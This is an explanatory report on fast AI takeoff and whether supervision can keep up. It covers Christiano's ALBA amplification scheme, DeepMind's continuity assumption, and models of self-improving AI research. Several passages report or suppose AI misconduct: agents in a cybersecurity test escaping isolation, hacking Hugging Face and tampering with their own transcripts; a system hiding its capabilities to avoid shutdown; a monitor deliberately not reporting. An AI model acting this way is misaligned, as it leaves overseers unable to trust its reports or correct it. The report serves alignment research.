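# Fast AI takeoff and the capability gap between AI systems and their supervisors

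## What takeoff, supervision and a capability gap mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows whether one will happen or how long it would last. If it took only months, the people who train and check AI systems could end up supervising systems much more capable than they are, and more capable than any other AI they have good reason to trust. Researchers disagree about whether supervision could keep up. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how fast AI improves with how smoothly it improves.

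The idea of an abrupt transition is old. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The modern version concerns the research and development that goes into AI, much of which AI systems already do. At the AI company Anthropic, their share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to figures that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

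Chan and colleagues also estimate that if AI took over that research entirely, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, assuming that returns to research effort stay at the level historical data suggest and no other bottleneck appears. Developers would then make what is now a year's progress in about five weeks. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate rests on limited data, that the evidence on whether scarce computing power would slow progress is mixed, and that long training runs might also limit the pace.

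### Speed in time and continuity in inputs

In this report, a fast takeoff is one that takes months or less. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarized by AI Impacts, reserves "fast" for minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years and "slow" for decades or centuries. That definition of "fast" is too strict for questions of supervision. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, so a takeoff that lasts months leaves room for very few rounds of building a system, studying it and correcting what went wrong.

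The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures takeoff speed differently in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth in economic history.

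The label has misled people ever since. Many writers came to use "slow" for any takeoff without sudden jumps, however long it takes. Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, objects that a smooth takeoff could well be shorter than a sudden one. If AI improves smoothly, each generation helps to build the next from early on, whereas if progress depends on one late breakthrough, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Tom Davidson, who models takeoff speeds, dislikes the terms for the same reason, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

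Speed in calendar time and continuity in inputs are separate properties of a takeoff. Continuity means that capability rises without large jumps as computing power ("compute"), data and research effort increase, however quickly those inputs grow. Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on continuity but not on any particular calendar speed. A break in continuity would look more like the atomic bomb, which Eliezer Yudkowsky used as an example in the debate with Christiano. No slightly worse nuclear weapon came first to give warning.

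A small calculation shows how progress can be smooth and still very fast. Let A stand for effective compute, meaning the computing power available to a developer once better software counts as extra hardware. Ord discusses models in which the growth of such a quantity depends on its present level:

dA/dt = kAʳ

With r = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. With r = 2, a value chosen only for illustration, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the second takes six, the third three, and the fourth six weeks. If every doubling also brings the same modest gain on a broad set of tests, a developer who plots test scores against doublings of effective compute sees a straight line. Plotted against time, the same scores rise gently for a year and then ever more steeply, approaching vertical at month 24.

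The wall is not a literal forecast. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects a real system to follow such a curve to the end, and shows that doing so would require the time for one trip round the loop (building a better system and putting it to work on the next) to shrink towards zero. If training runs still took months, growth would fall below the curve well before month 24. But the distinction between speed and smoothness doesn't depend on the wall. The example has two doublings between months 18 and 22.5, while the first doubling took a year, and capability never jumps relative to inputs.

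### What a supervisor does

A supervisor, or overseer, judges, rewards or corrects an AI system's behaviour. The supervisor may be a person, a team of people or another AI system. Supervision happens at different stages of a system's life, and it gets harder at every stage when the system knows more than its supervisor.

During training, the model produces answers, the supervisor scores them, and the training procedure makes highly scored kinds of answer more likely. Training therefore strengthens whatever the supervisor approves of, including mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind plan, gives the example of a person trying to say how good a move is by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which plays better than people do. If the person marks down a brilliant move because it looks odd, training pushes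 the program back towards human play. Worse, a model may give confident answers that survive the supervisor's scrutiny even though it has the information to tell that they are false. Rewarding those answers trains the model to be convincing rather than right.

Supervision also includes checking work, such as reading code, testing a design, or going through the log of what an AI agent did overnight. The checker doesn't always need to be as skilled as the worker, since confirming that a program runs is often easier than writing it. But much work has no such test. Judging whether a research plan is sound, or whether a thousand lines of working code contain a well-hidden flaw, may take as much skill as producing the plan or the code. The volume and speed of the work add to the checker's burden. Chan and colleagues also warn that as people take less part in AI research, they will lose opportunities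 to notice problems and the expertise to fix them.

The checker also depends on a record of what the AI agents did, which the agents may try to alter. In July 2026 OpenAI had roughly 1,200 of its agents working on cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues recount that agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and attempted to tamper with their own transcripts. A supervisor therefore can't simply assume the log is accurate, though the incident isn't evidence about what happens across a wide gap in ability.

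The last job is deciding whether to release a system or let it do more. For this, a developer needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. The easiest case to make is that tests indicate the system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues thought in 2025 that this argument might soon stop applying. Without it, the developer has to argue that its monitors would catch harmful behaviour in time, that training gave the system the intended goals, or that researchers understand the system's inner workings well enough to vouch for its safety. Shah and colleagues consider this last kind of argument far off.

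Tests meant to show that an AI system can't do something can mislead if the system hides its abilities. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky worries that a system could pretend to be less capable than it is if it expected people to switch it off for being too capable. A much weaker supervisor would have trouble telling a real limit from a fake one.

### How large is a gap, and a gap to whom?

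The capability gap is how much more able the supervised system is than its supervisor. A single number can describe it for some purposes, but ability varies by task. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than any human can, but it can't hold a conversation. OpenAI's GPT-6, a far more general system, still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced researchers complete when given hours or days. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general.

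A supervisor may therefore face a wide gap in one field and none in another, and it matters which field has the gap. An expert who can't follow a system's chess can still supervise its bookkeeping. A security team is in a much worse position when its model finds software flaws that nobody on the team can understand, even if the model writes poor essays. This unevenness also makes "slightly stronger" hard to define, because a system could be slightly stronger on average and far stronger at deception.

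A small step on a scale can also have large consequences. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it when it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same rate of improvement.

The capability gap also depends on who the supervisor is. A trusted system is one that its developers have good reason to believe is doing what they intend, perhaps because they have tested it thoroughly or because it is too weak to do much harm or to hide it. Once such a system exists, a new model's capabilities can be compared with those of the people in charge and with those of the best AI they trust. For example, a new model might propose a change to an operating system that no engineer can follow unaided but that an older, trusted model can explain line by line. The engineers may then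 be able to supervise the new model despite the wide gap between it and them, because the gap between it and the trusted model is narrow.

Everything then depends on the "good grounds". If the older model is untrustworthy, its explanation is useless, and Shah and colleagues say that a case for safety must allow for the possibility that an AI monitor deliberately fails to report what it sees. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

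Establishing trust in a model also takes time, and the faster AI progresses, the further the model falls behind the newest systems during testing. Suppose developers always need the same three months of testing before they can trust a model. In the example above, if testing begins at the very start, the newest systems have 14% more effective compute than the tested model by the time it ends. If testing begins at month 18, they have twice as much, and if it begins halfway through the twenty-first month, they have about seven times as much.

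### Three questions and three positions

Whether supervision can survive a fast takeoff depends on three questions. Do systems only slightly stronger than the trusted ones exist, or could someone build them? Would anyone build and study them in time? If they did, would the supervision work?

A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the next. Continuity in inputs bears on whether the intermediate systems are possible at all, but a developer able to build all of them could still skip most. Ord expects AI that improves AI to cause larger jumps in capability between model releases, which would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of moderately capable systems. Even if a developer did stop at every intermediate system, a supervisor could miss important errors across a narrow capability gap.

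One view in the debate is that a strong algorithm can always run in a weaker form, with a smaller model or less training or computing time, so supervision can advance in small steps however fast AI progresses. The opposing view is that in a fast takeoff, AI systems would still improve too quickly for their supervisors to keep up, leaving them with systems they can't judge. Some researchers propose handing supervision to a chain of AI systems, in which each trusted system helps to oversee or align the next, slightly stronger one.

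## The argument that a weaker copy can always be built

Suppose a company discovers a learning algorithm far better than any before it. If the company used all of its computing power to run the algorithm, it would produce a system that neither people nor any existing AI could supervise. But its engineers could instead run the same algorithm with a hundredth of the computing power, or on a much smaller model, and get a system that they can still judge. Once they trust that system, they can use it to help supervise a slightly stronger one, and repeat the process until they reach the full-strength system.

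The strongest form of the argument is that the size of the capability gap doesn't depend on the pace of progress. Even in a fast takeoff, the developer can choose how much more capable each system is than the last by adjusting something that determines capability, such as model size or training time. If the gap is too large for supervisors to cope with, the developer can make it smaller.

### Two claims about weaker versions

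This argument is about the relative difficulty of building things, though it is easy to mistake for a claim about history. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano reasons that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expects someone to build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and he thinks that version would already transform the world. Astral Codex Ten restates this as the common-sense point that if you can build something impressive now, you could probably have built a less impressive version a little earlier.

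Christiano also gives a commercial reason. If a developer can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train a weaker AI that would still transform the world, because they would have made enormous profits during those six months.

Shah and colleagues have another reason to expect precursors, based on how researchers divide their work. When thousands of people work on a valuable problem, they split it into many smaller ones. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the rest as bottlenecks. If solutions can substitute for one another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and such a sum rarely jumps. In both cases, a sudden jump in one line of work tends not to produce a sudden jump overall.

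Yudkowsky thinks all this proves much less than it seems to. In a debate that opens with his comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he grants that anyone who looks hard enough will find a slightly worse precursor to most inventions, but says the precursor may come too late or do too little to matter. For example, he says the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction did have an almost-critical precursor, but only an hour earlier. He also says that no cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth as many transactions. When Christiano published the essay, he wrote that he didn't think he understood the core arguments for a fast takeoff yet, and suspected that they were missing from his list or badly stated there.

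The engineering claim, by contrast, is that a developer who already has a strong algorithm can choose to run it at less than full strength. This can be true even if nobody ever built a useful precursor. The Chicago reactor had no predecessor that ran for a year at nine-tenths of its power, but Enrico Fermi's team could still approach a chain reaction gradually, by drawing the last control rod out in stages and taking readings after each one.

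A weaker system can also come first without being a weaker copy of its successor. DeepMind's first AlphaFold came before the much better AlphaFold 2 but had a different design. A weaker copy of AlphaFold 2 would have the same design with a smaller network or less training. The difference matters for supervision because what engineers learn from watching an older design may not carry over to the new one. And a long record of smooth progress across an industry doesn't guarantee that a particular algorithm can be made gradually weaker by scaling it down.

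The two claims share an assumption about how ability grows with training. Christiano's commercial argument requires that half the money would still buy a very valuable system. Yudkowsky replies that this takes for granted the kind of ability that comes by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of a network's internal numbers that makes up most training, so that half as much training yields a half or a tenth as much ability. If ability doesn't grow with training in this way, both the commercial argument and the engineering claim fail. If it does, the engineering claim holds, but the historical claim still requires somebody to have had the algorithm, the money and the motive six months earlier, and a company that could release a worse version of its product may see no reason to.

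### A slow supervisor for a fast learner

Being able to build a weaker system doesn't explain how it could supervise a stronger one. In December 2014, Christiano sketched an answer with a hypothetical person, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur. Arthur takes whichever action Hugh would rate most highly. This works best if the rater is very clever, and Hugh is only human. But Hugh can think for a long time about an action that Arthur chose quickly, and he can ask Arthur to help him rate it.

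The copy of Arthur that helps Hugh also needs supervision, so Hugh rates that copy too, with help from a further copy, and so on. In practice, this regress doesn't have to be carried out in full, because Hugh rates only a random sample of proposed actions and a model trained on his ratings predicts the rest. At the start, Arthur has seen few ratings and is little use as an assistant. As the ratings accumulate, Arthur improves, and he and Hugh together become a better judge than Hugh alone. Their joint judgments are then used to train Arthur further. In Christiano's picture, this continues until the technology, rather than the overseer, limits Arthur's capability.

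In February 2016 Christiano turned the idea into an explicit procedure, ALBA, with separate rounds and a stated reason why each round should be safe. Its purpose is clearest in slides where Christiano (2017) says he wants aligned versions of "whatever AI systems actually work", made by a method that keeps working as the ingredients improve. An aligned system is roughly one that tries to do what the people in charge of it want. Without such systems, he says, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI gains influence.

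ALBA therefore takes the learning algorithm as given. The slide about it includes a line of code that imports a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, from a module named "capabilities". The key challenge, according to the slide, is to produce the reward. The proposal is relevant to a fast takeoff because, if the method works for any learner whose capability can be turned down, it doesn't matter whether the learner came from thirty years of small improvements or a single week of progress.

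Besides the learner, the procedure needs the throttle, which Christiano writes as c, and amplification, which makes a system more capable by giving it more time, copies of itself and tools. The superscripts below indicate rounds, not powers.

1. Begin with a human supervisor, B⁰.
2. Set c so low that the algorithm will produce something less capable than the human. Train that system, A¹, on rewards from B⁰.
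3. Amplify A¹ to get B¹.
4. Raise c slightly and train A² on rewards from B¹.
5. Carry on in the same way, with Bⁿ⁻¹ supervising the training of Aⁿ and amplification turning Aⁿ into Bⁿ.

So A names the fast systems and B the slow ones, and the two alternate:

Aⁿ = Train(cₙ, Bⁿ⁻¹)

Bⁿ = Amplify(Aⁿ)

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero alternates between the same two steps. First, a search procedure uses quick move suggestions from a neural network to look ahead through many possible continuations, and finds better moves than the network would alone. The network is then trained to predict the search's results directly. The network corresponds to A, and the search built on top of it to B. But AlphaGo Zero gets its feedback from the rules of Go, which determine who has won, while ALBA is meant for work where no rule settles whether an answer is good, so its feedback has to come from the slow system's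 judgement.

In ALBA, no supervisor has to judge a system more capable than itself. A³ is weaker than A⁴, but A⁴'s supervisor is B³, which may be a thousand copies of A³ working together. They can spend an hour dividing up a question, checking one another's work and agreeing on a judgment of an answer that A⁴ gave in a second. B³ is slower than A⁴ and uses far more computation, and the purpose of training is to give the fast system as much of the slow system's ability as possible.

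### The two lemmas

The argument for ALBA's safety is an induction, a proof that the first step is sound and that whenever one step is sound, the next is too. It uses two lemmas.

The bootstrapping lemma, which is about amplification, is that if Aⁿ is aligned, then Bⁿ is aligned too and is more capable than the next learner, Aⁿ⁺¹, will be. The idea is that a group of systems with plenty of time, each trying to do what the human wants, will together try to do what the human wants and do it better.

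According to the oversight lemma, if Bⁿ⁻¹ is aligned and more capable than Aⁿ, then training Aⁿ on rewards from Bⁿ⁻¹ makes Aⁿ aligned. The idea is that a well-meaning supervisor that understands the learner's options better than the learner does will reward the right ones, and that the learner can't fool it.

The argument then proceeds by induction. The human is trivially aligned with themselves, and c starts low enough that A¹ is less capable than the human. The oversight lemma therefore implies that A¹ is aligned. The bootstrapping lemma implies that B¹ is aligned too, and B¹ is more capable than A² will be. The oversight lemma then applies to A², and the steps repeat for as many rounds as the developer likes. Both lemmas are informal claims about what trained systems will do, and nobody has proved them.

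The bootstrapping lemma is much easier to believe because the developer can raise c very slowly. Suppose amplification makes a system only 15% more capable. If each learner is 20% more capable than the last, it will overtake its amplified supervisor. If the developer raises c slowly enough that each learner is only 10% more capable than the last, the supervisor stays ahead. Any dependable gain from amplification allows a step of some size, so copies and extra time don't need to improve a system dramatically, but they must keep improving it for as long as c is rising.

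Christiano considers the oversight lemma the weakest step in the argument, because even a supervisor that is more capable than the learner may fail to think of something the learner has thought of. A teacher who knows more mathematics than a student can still miss a flaw in the student's proof, or fail to notice that an essay was copied from a book the teacher hasn't read. The danger is greater with AI systems because the learner tries a huge number of actions during training, and the training procedure favours whatever earned a reward. If one action in a million looks excellent but is harmful for a reason the supervisor overlooked, the learner may well find it.

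Making the supervisor more capable in general doesn't solve this problem, because a supervisor can be better at a subject than the learner without having every thought the learner has. The supervisor might solve it if it could inspect the learner's internal workings as well as its finished answer, because it could then see which considerations went into the answer and judge them. That would require reliable tools for reading a model's internals, which ALBA doesn't provide.

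Another difficulty is that the induction treats "aligned" as one property that a system either has or lacks at every level of ability. Consider a reward function that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary life and in the few strange situations that people have checked. An agent confined to ordinary life will behave well under it, so that agent is aligned at its own level of ability. A stronger agent could bring about situations that nobody considered when writing the function, and there the function may reward something terrible. So the bootstrapping lemma has to carry over both good behaviour and a disposition to work out what people would want in circumstances that neither they nor the weaker system has met.

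The slow supervisor also takes a lot of resources to run. Shah and colleagues expect the same of their own methods for making supervisors more capable with AI help. They suggest triage, in which a system that needs fewer resources looks at everything and passes only the most suspicious cases to the one that needs more. Hugh's random sample is an older answer to the same problem. Both approaches have a weakness that matters for ALBA, because the slow supervisor judges only a small fraction of what the learner does, all of it in situations that came up in training.

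### How many rounds?

The number of rounds is easy to calculate once the size of each step is fixed. If the developer raises c by a fraction g each round, then after n rounds c has grown by a factor of (1 + g)ⁿ. For a hundredfold rise, n must be large enough that

(1 + g)ⁿ ≥ 100

With g at 20%, a hundredfold rise takes 26 rounds. At 10% it takes 49, and at 5% it takes 95. Smaller steps make supervision easier, but halving the step roughly doubles the number of rounds. The size of the total rise matters much less. At 20% a round, a thousandfold rise takes 38 rounds, only 12 more.

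If c stands for computing power and the cost of a training run is proportional to it, training all these intermediate systems also costs less than their number might suggest, because most of the early runs are tiny compared with the last. In a hundredfold climb, all the runs together cost nearly six times as much as the final run if c grows by 20% a round, and nearly eleven times as much if it grows by 10%. These figures leave out the cost of supervisors and testing, and they don't cover how many months the 26 rounds at 20% would take.

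These figures describe steps in c, which the developer can measure, rather than steps in capability, which has no agreed ratio scale. A ratio scale has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing has twice as much of something as another. Temperature in Celsius has no true zero, so a day at 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as a day at 10. We can say that one training run used 20% more computing power than another, but not, in the same sense, that one system is 20% better at research or at deceiving people. The 10%, 15% and 20% in the amplification example only made the comparison concrete.

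So a developer who raises c by 20% each round may find that capability rises evenly, or that it barely changes for twenty rounds and then jumps on the twenty-first. The pattern may also depend on the throttle, since ten times as much training need not have the same effect as ten times as much time to think. ALBA does not require equal steps, so a careful developer would test what each new system can do and make the next step smaller if the last one raised capability more than expected.

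### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

ALBA considers a single developer who can adjust how capable a system is. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan makes a related assumption about AI progress in general. Shah and colleagues call it approximate continuity, meaning that progress is continuous in its inputs and that general capabilities will rise fairly predictably.

They deliberately set no limit on speed in calendar time, because they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. If that happened, they think there would be a significant chance of a large jump in progress over a short period. But continuity would still hold, because the jump would come from a surge in one of the inputs, research effort. They expect safety work to need AI assistance on a similar scale. Progress that looked like a jump when measured in weeks would then look ordinary relative to the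 amount of thinking that had gone into preparing for it.

Steps between systems can be large even when progress is continuous in this sense. A company that multiplied its computing power by a hundred between one model and the next could get a vastly more capable model while staying on a smooth curve. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume that the inputs increase gradually. In ALBA the developer chooses to make the increases gradual, whereas the DeepMind plan relies mostly on the expectation that they will be gradual under business as usual.

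The plan tolerates surprises that meet three conditions. First, they mustn't be too large: a model shouldn't go from being hopeless at a task to doing it reliably in one jump. Shah and colleagues care about reliability because the harms that worry them most depend on carrying out complex plans, and a model that succeeds only occasionally will probably fail at some step. Second, surprises mustn't be too frequent, because a company can make an emergency effort to deal with one but can't do so constantly. Third, they mustn't be too general. A model that suddenly becomes superb at finding software flaws can do only limited damage if it remains poor at everything else an attacker has to do.

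Much of the plan's strategy depends on this assumption. Developers can test their safety methods on each new generation of models and find the mistakes that appear only at higher capability. They can prepare for what the next several increases in scale might plausibly bring and leave stronger systems until there is more evidence about them, so they don't need a method today that would work for an AI of unlimited ability. They can also build particular defences early, such as better detection of misuse before models become skilled at cyberattacks, or more secure test environments before a model can copy itself out of one.

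All of this depends on knowing what current models can do, because a forecast based on the wrong starting point will be wrong. Shah and colleagues value gradual release partly for this reason, since users may discover an ability that the company missed. But if people outside the company find a new way to prompt or equip a model that makes it much more capable, every copy already in use improves at once, and nobody has run safety tests on the improved version. Someone other than the developer has then changed the model's capability, which in ALBA's terms means moving the throttle.

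The less predictable progress is, the wider safety margins have to be, until adequate protection becomes impractical. Shah and colleagues don't think AI is near that point, and they regard the evidence for roughly continuous progress as relatively robust. However, most of that evidence concerns trends across many models rather than one algorithm run at reduced strength.

### What the argument needs

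The strong form of the argument rests on five premises.

1. There is a smooth throttle. A small change in some quantity that the developer controls produces a small change in what the system can do.
2. There is a trusted starting point, a person or system that is fit to supervise the first learner.
3. There is time at each step to train the new system, study it, correct it and amplify it before anyone builds something much stronger.
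4. There is the will to take each step, even when the developer could skip ahead.
5. Supervision works across a small gap.

The throttle's effects have to be smooth, and being able to adjust it smoothly may not guarantee that. Fermi's control rod moved gradually, but the reaction depended on how many new neutrons each neutron went on to produce. In the debate that Yudkowsky and Christiano published, Yudkowsky points to the difference between 0.999 and 1.001. Below one, a chain reaction dies away, and above one it grows. He thinks AI that improves itself could have a similar threshold. The premise can still hold if the developer can see the threshold coming, as Fermi's team could from their readings. It is much harder to defend if the developer learns of the threshold only after the system has crossed it.

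In ALBA the trusted starting point is a human, so the premise that it can be trusted seems to need little defense. A real developer would probably start with a team of people and the best model they trust, because starting with unaided people would mean rebuilding step by step what existing systems can already do. Starting with a model saves many rounds but makes the trust harder to justify. If that trust is misplaced, the induction gives no assurance about later systems. A starting model that is secretly working against its developers may do so more capably once amplified, and the amplified version will assign the rewards used in training.

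How long ALBA would take and whether developers would use it are easy to overlook because neither is a property of the algorithm. ALBA describes what a developer could do, and it would be just as valid on paper if every round took a decade or no developer ever ran it. Christiano recognized this in his slides, where he says that if aligned AI can't match the alternatives, the remaining problem is legal and political, and its difficulty depends on how close the aligned version came.

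ALBA is designed to avoid the need for supervision across a small gap by keeping the amplified supervisor ahead of the learner. But the supervisor's lead is an average over many abilities, and a learner that is behind on average may be ahead in the one that matters, so in practice ALBA still needs such supervision. Shah and colleagues think an overseer has enough advantages to handle a system with moderately stronger capabilities or concepts, even if the same methods would fail against a superintelligence. They acknowledge that the theoretical difficulties are significant in the worst case. If they are right about moderate gaps, amplification doesn't have to keep the supervisor ahead in everything. If they are wrong, smaller steps help only to the extent that they also reduce the learner's unexpected strengths.

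## The argument that a fast takeoff outruns its supervisors

A developer who builds a weaker version of a powerful AI system needs time to train it, study it and correct its faults before building the next one. This work is worth doing only if the weaker system's behaviour reveals something about stronger ones. Some people who expect supervision to fail in a fast takeoff argue that developers would run out of time even if capability rose smoothly, or that a new kind of algorithm would pass through the useful intermediate stages almost at once. Others doubt that weaker systems would be informative, because they think a dangerous system would hide its intentions until it no longer had to. Answering one of these arguments does not answer the others.

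### Growth that feeds on itself

Better AI software lets a developer run more automated researchers on the same computers, and those researchers can improve the software again. Whether this loop slows down or keeps accelerating depends on how much an AI's intelligence increases when it applies that intelligence to improving itself. Yudkowsky (2013) calls this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

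Yudkowsky describes several possibilities. If each further gain requires exponentially more effort, self-improvement stalls, and even an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might not be worth building. If returns resemble those of the world economy, AI speeds up growth gradually and people have some chance to react. If returns are much higher, the first AI to improve itself reliably could rewrite its own software or get more computers, and become far more intelligent before anyone had built a new chip factory. He defends the last of these.

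Yudkowsky introduces the question with Fermi's reactor in Chicago, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. On 2 December 1942, each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If the reactor had reached 1.0006 on its immediate neutrons alone, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this, but someone who added uranium just to see what would happen could have caused a disaster. Yudkowsky thinks researchers understand intelligent algorithms much less well than Fermi understood uranium. He also points out that an AI, unlike uranium, might work around whatever is holding it back.

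A growth model from economics makes the loop more precise. Chan and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both use a version of it, which begins with this equation:

dA/dt = θ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. E is research effort, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. Doubling the effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, so if λ is below 1, additional researchers partly get in one another's way. The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If effort stays the same, the growth rate of A falls by a factor of 2^β each time A doubles.

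Now suppose AI does all the research. The number of automated researchers is proportional to the developer's computing power, C, and to the efficiency of the software, A. Substituting C × A for E gives

dA/dt = θ × C^λ × A^γ, with γ = λ − β + 1

Doubling A now has two effects. It doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ and β are equal, the effects cancel and growth is exponential. If λ/β exceeds 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before and growth is faster than exponential, even though the developer adds no computers.

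Nobody knows whether the ratio exceeds 1 for AI research. The best data come from chess. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) measures the progress of the chess program Stockfish by its Elo rating, a score based on game results. The difference between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning. The paper counts a gain of about 100 points as a doubling of efficiency, because running the program twice as fast raises its rating by roughly that much. It measures effort by the number of tests a day on Fishtest, the main platform for testing Stockfish.

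Shah and colleagues report a resulting estimate of 0.83 for λ/β, with a standard error of 0.15. Taken at face value, this implies that a chess program that did its own research would improve ever more slowly. But the estimate is only a little over one standard error below 1, and if the true ratio were exactly 1, errors of this size would produce an estimate of 0.83 or lower about one time in eight. Chess is also a narrow problem, and progress on it hasn't been smooth. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers began using a small neural network to evaluate positions.

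Other estimates are higher. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a ratio of 1.25, citing results for several kinds of software, including chess. Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a ratio of nearly 1.4. According to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models fall on both sides of 1, and the underlying measures of effort and progress are very imperfect. Epoch AI cautions in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that such a simple model can overstate the case for runaway growth. Shah and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive but think developers should prepare for the possibility.

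A small difference in these exponents matters a lot for supervisors. Suppose λ − β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling then takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, because 2^−0.5 is about 0.71. The table compares this case with the exponents that Chan and colleagues use and with a case that matches the chess estimate (β = 1 and λ = 0.83).

| | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = 0.39 (Chan and colleagues) | λ − β = −0.17 (chess) |
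|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| Tenth doubling | 8 days | 16 days | 17 months |
| Whole series of doublings | ends within 21 months | ends after about 25 months | never ends |

With λ − β at 0.5, the software becomes 32 times as efficient in the first 17 months and another 32 times as efficient in the three months after that. As in the earlier example, real growth would fall below the curve before the end. Until then the software passes through every intermediate level, but very briefly. If people need a month to examine each new system, then from the seventh doubling onwards, a system twice as efficient will arrive before they have finished examining the previous one.

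Christiano doesn't deny that progress could accelerate like this. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he describes AI that makes the whole field twice as fast, doubles its pace again six months later, and again three months after that. He replies that the same AI can work on safety. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects AI to help in a small way, by suggesting ideas and finding problems with them, well before it can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time it can double that pace, it could also greatly accelerate alignment research.

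The worked example gives this reply some support. The tenth doubling takes one twenty-third as long as the first but uses about 23 times as much research labour, because there are so many more automated researchers by then. If a fixed share of that labour went into supervision, each new system would get more scrutiny than the last. However, people would have only eight days to contribute during the tenth doubling. Nearly all the scrutiny would have to come from AI, and it would be worth little unless that AI was trustworthy.

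Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how the loop begins. Christiano expects AI's ability to improve itself to grow gradually, without crossing a crucial threshold. Yudkowsky replies that AI that is mediocre at improving itself may come only a month, or possibly an hour, before AI that is great at it. Christiano does think an abrupt takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started using it.

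### A new algorithm that needs little research

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a fast takeoff that would hardly need the feedback loop. He doesn't think large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent, by which he means able to figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects someone to find a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's, that will go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly.

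His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, which consists of about a hundred million repeating units. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, yet people with that one design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and researchers haven't yet discovered.

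He guesses that a system of human ability would need something like a single gaming graphics chip, even to train it from scratch. That would be a thousandth of the computing power developers used to train language models in 2022. With ten or so of the chips now common in data centres, training might take a couple of weeks. He estimates that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, whereas the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* puts it at millions. He thinks this would take about two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that passes both points within the same week.

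Byrnes thinks so little work would remain because the early stages are the hard part. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human writing, but he thinks imitation also limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, and it would attract little attention until it could do something language models couldn't. By then, he argues, its developers would already have overcome nearly every obstacle to superintelligence. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting a program like AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, he says, but making it strongly superhuman then takes very little more.

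If such a powerful algorithm were possible, one might expect an AI company to have already found at least a crude but profitable version. Christiano makes a similar argument in his debate with Yudkowsky. He grants that individual projects improve abruptly all the time, but says those at the leading edge have already made the easy gains. He thinks leaps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers, and he expects them to be rare in an industry that has invested trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky replies that an industry can spend a fortune without working on the right approach. Other companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but he says no comparable team was trying to build a similar system.

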